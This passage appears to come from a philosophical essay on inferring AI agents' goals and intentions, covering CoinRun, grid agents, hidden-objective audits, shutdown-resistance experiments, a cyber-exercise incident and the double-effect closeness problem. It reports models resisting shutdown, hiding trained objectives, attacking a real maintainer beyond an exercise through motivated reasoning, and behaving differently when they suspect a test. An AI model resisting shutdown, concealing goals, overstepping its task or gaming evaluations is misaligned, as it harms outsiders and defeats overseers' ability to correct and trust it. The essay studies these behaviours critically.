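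CoinRun allows an exact version of this case without a lightning strike. Suppose researchers train two networks from the same starting weights, with the same random seed and the same levels. In one run, the character gets ten points for touching the coin. In the other, it gets ten points for reaching the end of the level, where the coin always is during training, and would get them even if the coin were missing. The two events happen at the same moment, and both end the level. The training algorithm therefore receives the same screens and rewards in both runs, and produces two networks with identical weights.

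If the researchers then move the coin, both networks run past it in the same way. On Papineau's theory, one has failed to get the coin and the other has succeeded in reaching the end. On Neander's, they probably represent the same things, because they have the same sensitivities. On Butlin's account, both have the goal of greater reward, and on the dispositional view, they can't differ at all.

Historical categories are common in biology, even if it seems strange that the goals should depend on a line of game code that had no effect on either network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if biologists sorted organs only by what they can do now, Swampman's kidneys would count as kidneys and those of many dialysis patients would not.

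### Function and motive

Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits. After a rat has learned where the water is in a maze, the psychologists move the water. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops going to the old place, and of a habit if it keeps going there. By this test, the CoinRun policy's run is a habit as far as the coin is concerned, though the policy might still have the goal of going right. On Butlin's account, the policy has a goal either way, because training kept its moves for the rewards they led to. These conclusions don't conflict, because Butlin's account concerns a function, which is what training kept the behaviour for, while the rat experiment looks for a motive that guides the animal's choices now.

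This doesn't settle everything, because Millikan and Papineau think that history also fixes the contents of beliefs and desires, and so of motives. They mean this as a discovery about what desires are, much as chemists discovered what water is. No experiment on the two identical networks could refute them, since both would give the same results. But we can still ask which notion a particular question requires. For example, an engineer who calls the policy defective is judging it by its function.

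The distinction between means and side effects requires a motive. Ward and colleagues test for one by considering whether the agent would act differently now if it were going to get the outcome anyway. Selection history can also be used to distinguish a function from a side effect, as with the heart's pumping and its thumping, but this can give a different answer. Suppose crates often blocked the way to the coin in training, and the policy learned to smash them because that opened the way. Smashing crates then has the function of opening the way. If the policy simply charges at every crate it sees, it will also smash crates that block nothing. Its history makes the smashing a means, although the policy isn't smashing crates to open the way.

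Having a motive takes more than regularly producing an effect. Millikan describes a man, James, who wins people over by admiring their children. Anyone who knows him can predict this effect, but he adores all children and isn't trying to win anyone over. Ward and colleagues' test correctly implies that he doesn't intend the effect, because he would admire the children just as warmly if their parents already liked him.

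Treating a network's function as its motive gives the wrong result for the two identical networks. In a level where the coin is halfway along and a crate blocks the path beyond it, both run past the coin and smash the crate. Judged by their histories, one smashed it as a means of reaching the end, while for the other, whose function was to get the coin, smashing it served no purpose. Yet if the researchers opened a way around the crate, either both networks would take it or neither would. If both would, then both had smashed the crate to get past it, whichever event triggered the reward in training.

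## Language-model agents with known and disputed goals

If the CoinRun policy has a goal, that goal came entirely from training. A language-model agent also receives a prompt describing its task, so a surprising action may come from something it learned in training, from the phrasing of the task, or from a mistake about its situation. Because prompts are easy to change, researchers can alter one sentence, run the same model a thousand times and see whether its behaviour changes.

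### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in small grids. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before choosing each move. Its moves got worse in larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so this agent, unlike the CoinRun agent, doesn't seem to prefer one direction.

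In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

The second figure is less dramatic than it seems because about 97% of the agent's moves in these grids were optimal, so the key can have drawn it off course in only about one move in fifty. A wrong move chosen at random would also bring the agent closer to the key about half the time. The 17% may include some accidents, since a key can lie on the agent's way.

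A better test used grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to keys, with no other reason to prefer either route, would have done so in about half. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, so the key may also have distracted it slightly.

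Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the task in the prompt. On that account, the agent is attracted to keys. Alternatively, it could wrongly believe that it will need the key, as the agent in Keys and Chests might have believed. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have been enough to suggest that there was a door to open.

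The agent probably did not firmly believe that it needed the key. It fetched the key every time there was a door, so if it had been convinced that it needed the key, it should have fetched it in far more than 17% of the grids without a door. But an occasional suspicion that the key might be useful would fit the results about as well as a weak attraction to it. Either would affect the agent's choice most when collecting the key required no detour, as on the two equal routes.

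Changing the prompt or the object could separate the suspicion from the attraction. Stating in the prompt that the grid contains no doors should remove only the suspicion. Replacing the key with a coin would also help, because coins are associated with success in games but open nothing.

### The agent's map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues wanted to check whether the wrong moves made sense given how the agent represented the grid, so they trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activity just before the model began its written reasoning. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even in the largest grids, it located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

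The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The agent's moves were optimal on those maps 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. One would expect this from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but is slightly wrong about where things are. This explanation resembles account (d) for CoinRun, in which the agent has the right goal and a false belief, but here the evidence for the belief comes from a separate measurement rather than from the behaviour the belief is meant to explain.

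The decoded maps explain the agent's moves less well than these figures suggest. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87% of the moves matched the real grid, which is more than matched the decoded one, so the probe probably recovers only an imprecise version of what the agent uses. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will match a wrong map by chance. When the researchers considered several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as right.

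The probes don't establish that the agent acts on this map, either. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's choice of moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. Changing one layer at the formatting markers, where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

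Probe results also depend on when the model is probed. The decoded maps were 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterward, while a different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Researchers looking for the agent's destination would therefore do better to probe before it reasons. The map probes could label a square only as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid, so researchers would also need a probe trained to recognize doors to find out whether the agent imagined one in the grids with a useless key.

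### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody can check these interpretations against the right answer, because nobody knows what GPT-OSS-20B is aiming at. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, such as favouring answers with some irrelevant feature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases of this kind and not to reveal that it was doing so.

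Several teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Their methods included behavioural tests, tools for examining the network's internals and searches of the training data. Several of them identified both the objective and the biases behind it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

Training history was the most useful evidence for this model, but it would probably help less with goal misgeneralization. Marks and colleagues had put the objective into the model through its training data, so an auditor could search the data for signs of it. CoinRun's ordinary training levels contain no such signs. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what auditors can do without the training data.

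*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise much larger. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

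The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. Its success rate was highest, at 58.0%, when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools for examining the network's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. One technique, which altered the network's activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

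Internals could contain more evidence than these results suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which revealed useful clues when tested alone often failed to help the auditor, because the auditor used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from noise or didn't turn the clues into a good guess. A more skilled auditor might have done better with the same tools. The comparison also leaves out training data, which had mattered most in the earlier audit.

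As with the coloured mazes, behavioural tests were limited by which possibilities someone had thought to test. One tool gave the auditor transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios, many of them about serious sabotage. With these transcripts, the auditor recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it recognized models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

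Audit results depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The plain-text method succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. It brought only modest gains for models trained on conversations, and these largely disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find than either kind of trained behaviour, so these results cannot be applied to it.

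Most of the audits also don't identify a motive. An auditor who discovers that a model tends to flatter people still doesn't know whether it does so to please them, to keep them talking or out of habit. Marks and colleagues' auditors had to identify what the model's odd habits were for, which is closer to the question about CoinRun.

### Continuing after a shutdown notice

When researchers haven't planted a known goal in a model, they have to test rival motives by changing the situation. The best-studied dispute began in 2025, when Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some language models prevented a shutdown they had been told about and kept working on the maths problems they had been given.

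This looks like an attempt to survive, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes a more mundane explanation. The prompt had told the models to solve the problems, and shutting down would have prevented that. Even when the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, they might not have known which instruction took priority. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers varied the instructions and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

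| Situation | If it wants only to finish the task | If it strongly wants to keep running | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives during the task | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Same, with advance instructions to allow the shutdown | Depends which instruction it puts first | Resists | 84% |
| Same, but allowing the shutdown explicitly comes first | Complies | Resists | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace it | Complies | Resists | 100% |
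| Original instructions, but the notice arrives after the task | Complies | Resists | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the next action allowed the shutdown. A model that first tried to save its answers counted as non-compliant, so the 7% compliance rate in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

The last row is especially useful because its instructions did not mention shutdown. The only change was that the work was already done, and this was enough to stop the model from resisting. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the researchers had guaranteed the outcome that the model might have been resisting to achieve. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of this version and of the two versions with clearer instructions.

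If 1,000 runs show no resistance, the true rate of resistance in that situation is unlikely to be above 0.3%. This rules out a strong and general desire to keep running in these three models, at least in this environment. A model could still have a weak desire to keep running but care more about obeying. Google DeepMind accepts this, and adds that Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. If Gemini believed that, it had little reason to see the notice as a threat to its existence.

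Besides giving the shutdown priority, the clearer instructions explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting that misunderstanding rather than from resolving a conflict between instructions.

Palisade's later experiments gave more mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a version with thirteen models, in which o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced it to 2%.

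Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so ambiguity is a well-supported explanation for some models and a plausible guess for this one. Grok 4 might put more weight on finishing the task, or less on instructions about shutdown, or it might want to keep running. The fall to 2% shows that an instruction could outweigh whatever caused its resistance, but doesn't identify the cause.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that ambiguity did not explain even the other models' behaviour. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, the models followed that reasoning, and an explicit instruction merely outweighed it. Another commenter replied that a narrower version of this argument is enough to explain the results: this shutdown would interrupt this task. The commenter added that the results give no evidence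 of a wider tendency towards self-preservation.

Both sides can accept that the models stayed on to finish the task, which makes staying on a means and not a final goal. They disagree about how readily models will apply the same reasoning to other tasks as they become more capable, and an environment with one kind of task can't settle that.

A weak desire to keep running would be easier to detect in a choice that involved no conflict. As in the grids with two equal routes, researchers could offer two equally good ways of completing a task, one of which leaves the model running longer, without saying which to take. A model that cared only about the task should have no consistent preference between them.

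### Controls and mundane explanations

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, often lacks controls like these. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers recorded impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting signs, and that otherwise Nim often seemed to sign more or less at random until food arrived.

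In AI research, Summerfield and colleagues object to a similar reliance on anecdotes, to the lack of a stated null hypothesis, and to words such as "scheming" that assume a motive. They also distinguish capability from propensity. In one study they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. If the model then disables an oversight mechanism, this shows it can do so, but the motive may have come entirely from the prompt.

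This criticism applies to the first reading of the shutdown results, which lacked controls until Google DeepMind changed the instructions. It doesn't show that the suspected motives are absent, and Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that it does. Language models are also better experimental subjects than apes in one respect, because researchers can restart a model from the same point with one sentence changed. They couldn't return Nim to the moment before a sign and remove the trainer's cue.

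*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post about diagnosing such behaviour, reports that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the best way to check a suspected motive. It also warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has altered, and recommends combining several methods. In one case, DeepSeek's R1 model deceived someone because it was keeping its behaviour consistent with earlier actions that the researchers had written for it. A related paper, *Model Incrimination*, treats confusion as another innocent cause to rule out before inferring a bad motive.

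The test environment can also produce the apparent motive. *how to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns about conflicting directives and small nudges, which test designers can easily overlook. An investigation of the model's behaviour may then explain the effects of the test but reveal little about what the model wants.

Incidents in ordinary use avoid that problem, because nobody designed them to provoke the model. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to deceive people or work against their wishes. From about 3.4 million posts made between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 separate incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed their first screening rose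 only 1.7-fold.

A language model scored each report from 0 to 9, and only reports that scored at least 5 counted. A score of 5 required an explanation related to scheming to be more plausible than an innocent one. The scoring instructions were to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. This rule assigns a high prior probability to mistakes, which is sensible for reports from surprised or annoyed users.

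The rule makes the count more conservative, but it doesn't make any single attribution secure. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Many of the counted incidents involved only one part of scheming, such as acting against a user's wishes without hiding it.

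The rise over time may have other causes. People may have started using AI agents for more tasks, and the study compares incidents with the number of posts about AI, not the number of conversations. Screenshots are also poor evidence about motives because each shows only one run. An agent that deleted files after a user had told it not to may have ignored the instruction, lost track of it or misunderstood which files it covered. To find out, someone would have to run the agent again with the instruction repeated or the files clearly named.

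### Correcting a model's false belief

Researchers were able to do this after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had no part in the exercise, and it described him as a simulated character.

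If the model really believed this, it may have had an acceptable goal and a false belief, as in account (d). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by correcting the belief. On long tasks, the model periodically continues from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulated copy of the situation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

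With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked, and even with 16 additions it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers changed as the evidence accumulated but its actions didn't, so a simple false belief doesn't explain its behavior. There are at least two other possible explanations. The model may have known that the maintainer was real and continued anyway, or the knowledge it used to answer questions may have had little influence on its actions during the task. The second would be a little like the CoinRun network, whose critic valued the end wall while its actor ran through it. In either case, it is hard to say what belongs in the agent's own model of the world, and Ward and colleagues'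 definition of intention depends on that model.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe the behaviour as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable models from the same company did.

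Some of this bias could have a simpler cause. People and services in such exercises are often simulated, so a model that strongly expected this might misread ambiguous evidence even if none of its goals favored a particular conclusion. That would explain the bad arguments, but not why the model attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that the maintainer was real.

The researchers think the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks, but they call their evidence indirect. Much of it consists of the model's answers and written reasoning, which are only one fallible clue to its motives. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three.

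### Models that suspect a test

The statement that the maintainer was simulated was false during the Mythos 5 incident but true in the later experiments on the incident, where a simulator produced everything the model saw. A model that noticed the simulation could have attacked in the justified belief that nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it was too aware of the simulation.

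Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers want, but the model's suspicions about the test can bias the results in either direction. If the model thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which would make the test exaggerate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may hold back, which would make the test understate the danger.

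Both occurred in a larger study of 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it isn't clear how it would act in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models attacked very rarely, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But those models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Their lower attack rates may therefore reflect better motives or a better ability to recognize tests.

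A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, let alone acting on it. But if a model often considers this possibility, repeating the same test won't distinguish between the two explanations of its good behaviour.

A made-up example shows how much evidence this can remove. Suppose that a model misbehaves in half of the runs where it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will misbehave in 49% of them, and ten clean runs in a row would happen about 0.1% of the time. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, it will misbehave in only 2.5%, and the chance of ten clean runs is

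$$0.975^{10}\approx 0.78.$$

A model with no bad motives would pass all ten. Ten clean runs would favour that model by more than 800 to 1 in the first case, but hardly at all in the second. In the second case, a recognizable test reveals about as little as a CoinRun level with the coin at the end wall.

Looking only at runs where the model voiced no suspicion wouldn't fully solve the problem. Few such runs remain if the model usually suspects a test, and a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Monitors review a system's actions and written reasoning, so that reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model suspects. Anthropic has also looked for this awareness inside the network, and a LessWrong post by cheema,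 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), discusses the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice Mythos made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

As cheema points out, finding that test awareness is connected to a choice doesn't establish which way it pushed the model or how far, and Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either. Researchers could estimate the effect by weakening the model's internal signs of test awareness and rerunning the same scenarios. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, its good conduct in the original test would be much better evidence of its motives. Researchers would need to check the edit, though, because one that also made the model less careful could cause bad behaviour by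 itself.

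## Which harms in the experiments were aimed at

Three of the policies that Shah and colleagues describe did something bad enough to raise the question of whether they meant to. One cut down every tree in its world, one followed a misleading partner into repeated penalties, and one told a user how to shoplift. As with the broken barrier, whether each policy intended the harm depends on what its goal was.

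| Outcome | Goal ascribed to the policy | Class of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No trees left | Chop as fast as possible | Side effect, or part of the chopping |
| No trees left | Chop as much as possible over time, expecting trees to grow back | Mistake |
| No trees left | Clear the grid | End |
| Penalties | Follow the partner | Side effect |
| Penalties | Visit the spheres in the right order, trusting the partner | Mistake |
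| The user steals | Give an informative answer | Side effect |
| The user steals | Satisfy users by getting them what they want | Means |
| The user steals | Inform people only when it does no harm, but fail to recognize the harm | Mistake |

A mistake here is an outcome that a policy causes only because it is wrong about what its action will do. If the policy is a device, it intended none of these outcomes.

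### A grid without trees

The agent in Tree Gridworld starts with ten trees on a 10-by-10 grid and gets a point for each one it chops down. It keeps learning as it goes, and nobody resets the grid, so it has to live with whatever it does to the forest. When $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is below ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

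Almost all of the damage comes from chopping the last tree. On average, a new tree takes three or four steps to appear when nine are standing, about twelve when one is standing, and a million when none are.

Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal at this stage somewhere between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. An agent that only wants to chop fast gains nothing from an empty grid. If a fire cleared the grid, the agent would have nothing left to chop, so by Ward and colleagues' test the empty grid is a side effect. But the agent can't chop a tree without removing it, so saying that it aimed to chop all the trees but not to remove them sounds like an excuse.

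The agent may instead have emptied the grid by mistake, because it wanted a lasting supply of wood and expected the trees to grow back. Early in training it chopped so few trees that the grid was usually full, so it had little experience of what happens in a sparse one.

To measure the agent's tendency to chop at different stages of training, the researchers put it in grids with one to ten trees for 200 steps. A new tree immediately replaced each felled one, so the number of trees stayed constant. On their scale, an agent that moves at random scores roughly 0, and one that always heads for a tree scores 1. Around the time the forests collapsed, the agent still tended to chop when only one to three trees were standing. Much later, it hardly chopped at all with six or fewer trees, but its tendency to chop was much stronger with seven.

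The agent chopped trees even when few were left, but that doesn't show why. An agent in a hurry, one that expected the trees to regrow, and one that wanted them gone would all have chopped. The agent's later restraint counts against a lasting wish for an empty grid. But training had changed the policy by then, so this is weak evidence about what the earlier policy wanted.

The critic's reward forecasts just before the collapse might help to tell a side effect from a mistake. A high forecast for a grid with a single tree would suggest that the network expected regrowth, as far as it expected anything. A low forecast would suggest that some part of the network registered the damage while the actor kept chopping. Shah and colleagues don't report these forecasts.

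It would be harder to test whether the agent wanted wood or a cleared grid. An experimenter could add a square that burns down all the trees and gives no reward. Only an agent that wanted the trees gone would use it. But this agent learns what things do by getting or missing out on reward, so teaching it about the square might change the goal the experimenter wanted to test.

### A misleading partner

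The sphere-visiting agent trained alongside an expert bot that sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and, once the bot had gone, to keep visiting the five spheres in the order it had seen. It got no reward for following, but training included a separate task of predicting the bot's position, which may have made the bot especially easy for the network to track.

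In the test, a misleading partner was present throughout, and the agent was penalized for following it to the spheres in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as imitating its partner. If that is right, the penalties were a side effect, because the agent would have followed just as closely if the spheres had done nothing. If the agent instead wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and relied on the partner to show it that order, following was a means and the penalties were the result of a mistake. The agent is unlikely to have sought the penalties as an end, since an agent that did would have done badly in training.

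If a person kept following the partner despite the visible penalties, that would be good evidence that they didn't care about the right order, since anyone who did care would soon stop following such a bad guide. It is weaker evidence about the agent, because the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty could be the partner's fault.

In training, the agent kept visiting the spheres after its partner left, which is some evidence that it cared about them. An agent that wanted only to follow would have had no reason to continue. But it might have learned two routines, one for following and one for repeating a route when alone.

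A useful test, which Shah and colleagues do not report, would be to remove the misleading partner halfway through. If the agent then looked for a better order, it had been able to learn from the penalties but had followed the partner anyway. If it repeated the wrong order, it had either believed the partner or was running the second routine.

Another option is a partner that wanders without touching any spheres, which an agent interested in the spheres should soon abandon. The researchers did try a bot that acted at random and reported the agent's score with it, but a score doesn't show how closely the agent stayed with the bot.

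### Advice on shoplifting

OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3. GPT-3 responded to the question about stealing from a grocery store with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT's readiness to answer therefore seems to have come from the tuning, but this comparison doesn't show what the answer was meant to achieve.

If a model tells a user how to steal because it aims to inform people, it intends the user to learn how to steal, since that is what informing them involves, but it need not intend any theft. If it wants satisfied users and expects a successful theft to satisfy this one, it intends the theft as a means. If it wants to withhold harmful information but doesn't recognize the question as harmful, it has answered by mistake.

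Very little evidence distinguishes these accounts. Shah and colleagues discussed one answer and did not vary the question. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for answering harmful questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. If so, even a full record of the ratings might not favour one goal over another.

The question could easily have been varied by having the user add that they own the shop and want to prevent theft, or that they are curious and have no plans to steal. A model that aims at successful thefts should then answer differently, while a model that aims to inform could give much the same answer. Asking the model whether the original request was harmful would help test for a mistake, although Mythos 5's answers about its targets predicted its actions poorly.

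Observers may also be too quick to see an aim in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If InstructGPT had explained how to win at chess, few people would say that it intended some stranger to lose. An analyst who thinks it intended a theft should be able to name a difference between the two answers other than that one is worse.

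### How finely to describe an outcome

The excuse that the agent aimed to chop the trees but not to remove them is an example of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Someone who describes outcomes finely enough can call almost any harm unintended. The problem arose in debates over the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it.

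Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. Floodwater is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot finds this ridiculous, but asks what the criterion of "closeness" would be if anything very close to an aim counts as part of it.

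In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder with the case of a terror bomber who attacks civilians to demoralize the enemy. The bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so he can say that their actual deaths are not part of his plan.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* has an example closer to goal misgeneralization. A hired killer is told to break into a zoo and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He says he intended to kill a mammal and that it made no difference to him that this one was human. A proxy goal can pick out its target in the same way. The agent with the misleading partner may aim for "the sphere my partner is heading for", and it makes no difference to the agent that this is also the wrong sphere.

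McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if only the narrowest description of a means counts as intended. Under that reading, any safety test that checked only whether a policy intended a harm would be just as permissive.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, responds by dropping the requirement that the agent intend the harm. In this version, an action is harder to justify if the agent intends to affect someone in a way that will in fact harm them. The explorers plainly intend to affect the man in the exit, and the bomber intends to affect the civilians. This is objectionable because they treat their victims as available for their own purposes.

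Quinn's proposal gives plausible results for some AI cases. When Mythos 5 attacked an outsider's software project, it intended to do something to that project, so under the proposal it doesn't matter whether it also intended to harm the maintainer. InstructGPT didn't intend its answer to do anything to a shop, so a theft would still be a side effect. But the proposal is about using people, so it doesn't help with trees or with penalties that fall on the agent itself.

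It also puts into the worse class some actions that defenders of the doctrine want to keep out of it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others deliberately involves himself in something that kills him, but defenders usually want to call his death a side effect.

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, keeps the focus on harm. He first points out that the bomber has left out a step. The bomber makes people look dead by killing them, so their deaths are a means to their looking dead. But the bomber can still say that he aims only to hit people hard enough to make them look dead.

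To block this, FitzPatrick proposes that a harm is too close to a means if the means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. The death of the man in the cave consists in his being blown to pieces, so the explorers can't aim at one without the other if they understand what dynamite does. Diverting a runaway trolley away from a crowd, by contrast, merely causes the death of a person further down the other track.

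For the tree-chopping agent, this criterion separates the loss of the trees from the long wait for new ones. Chopping down a tree is removing it, so an agent that aims to chop all ten aims to remove all ten. The wait is a further result that depends on the regrowth rule, so it can still be a side effect. FitzPatrick assumes that the agent knows how the means and the harm are related, which is doubtful for a policy that has rarely seen an empty grid.

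Computer games make the criterion harder to apply. The same move makes a tree disappear and adds a point to the score, but a programmer could easily separate these effects. A defender of the agent could therefore say that it aimed at the event that scores a point, and that the tree's disappearance was just another effect. FitzPatrick accepts that his account leaves grey areas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of the closeness problem, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that its strongest form remains unsolved.

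### The same problem in a causal model

This argument about descriptions also arises under a formal definition of intention, when someone chooses the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with another trolley case. A trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to send it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. A man is standing on the loop, and hitting him will stop the trolley before it reaches the five.

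| Variables in the model | What stops the trolley | The man dies anyway, but nobody pulls the lever | His death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, death, trolley stops | The hit | The trolley kills the five | Not intended |
| Death, trolley stops | The death | The trolley stops | Intended |

In the first model, guaranteeing the man's death doesn't save the five, because only the hit stops the trolley. The agent would still have to pull the lever, so it intends the hit and not the death. The second model has the same trolley, lever and agent preferences, but no separate variable for the hit. Guaranteeing the death in this model saves the five without the lever, so the agent intends the death.

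Bennett's bomber and FitzPatrick disagree in much the same way. In FitzPatrick's first reply, the events form a chain in which bombs kill people and their deaths make them look dead. The bomber retreats to a fork, in which the impact of the bombs separately kills people and makes them look dead. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the deaths are a means in the chain and a side effect in the fork, so it can't be used to decide which model is right.

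Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second trolley model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Researchers could test whether a trained network separates two outcomes by looking for activity that tracks one and not the other, then checking whether changing that activity affects the policy's moves. In Tree Gridworld, scoring a point and losing a tree always happened together, so training didn't require the network to represent them separately. If it didn't represent them separately, the model should have a single variable for both, and the agent intended to remove the trees.

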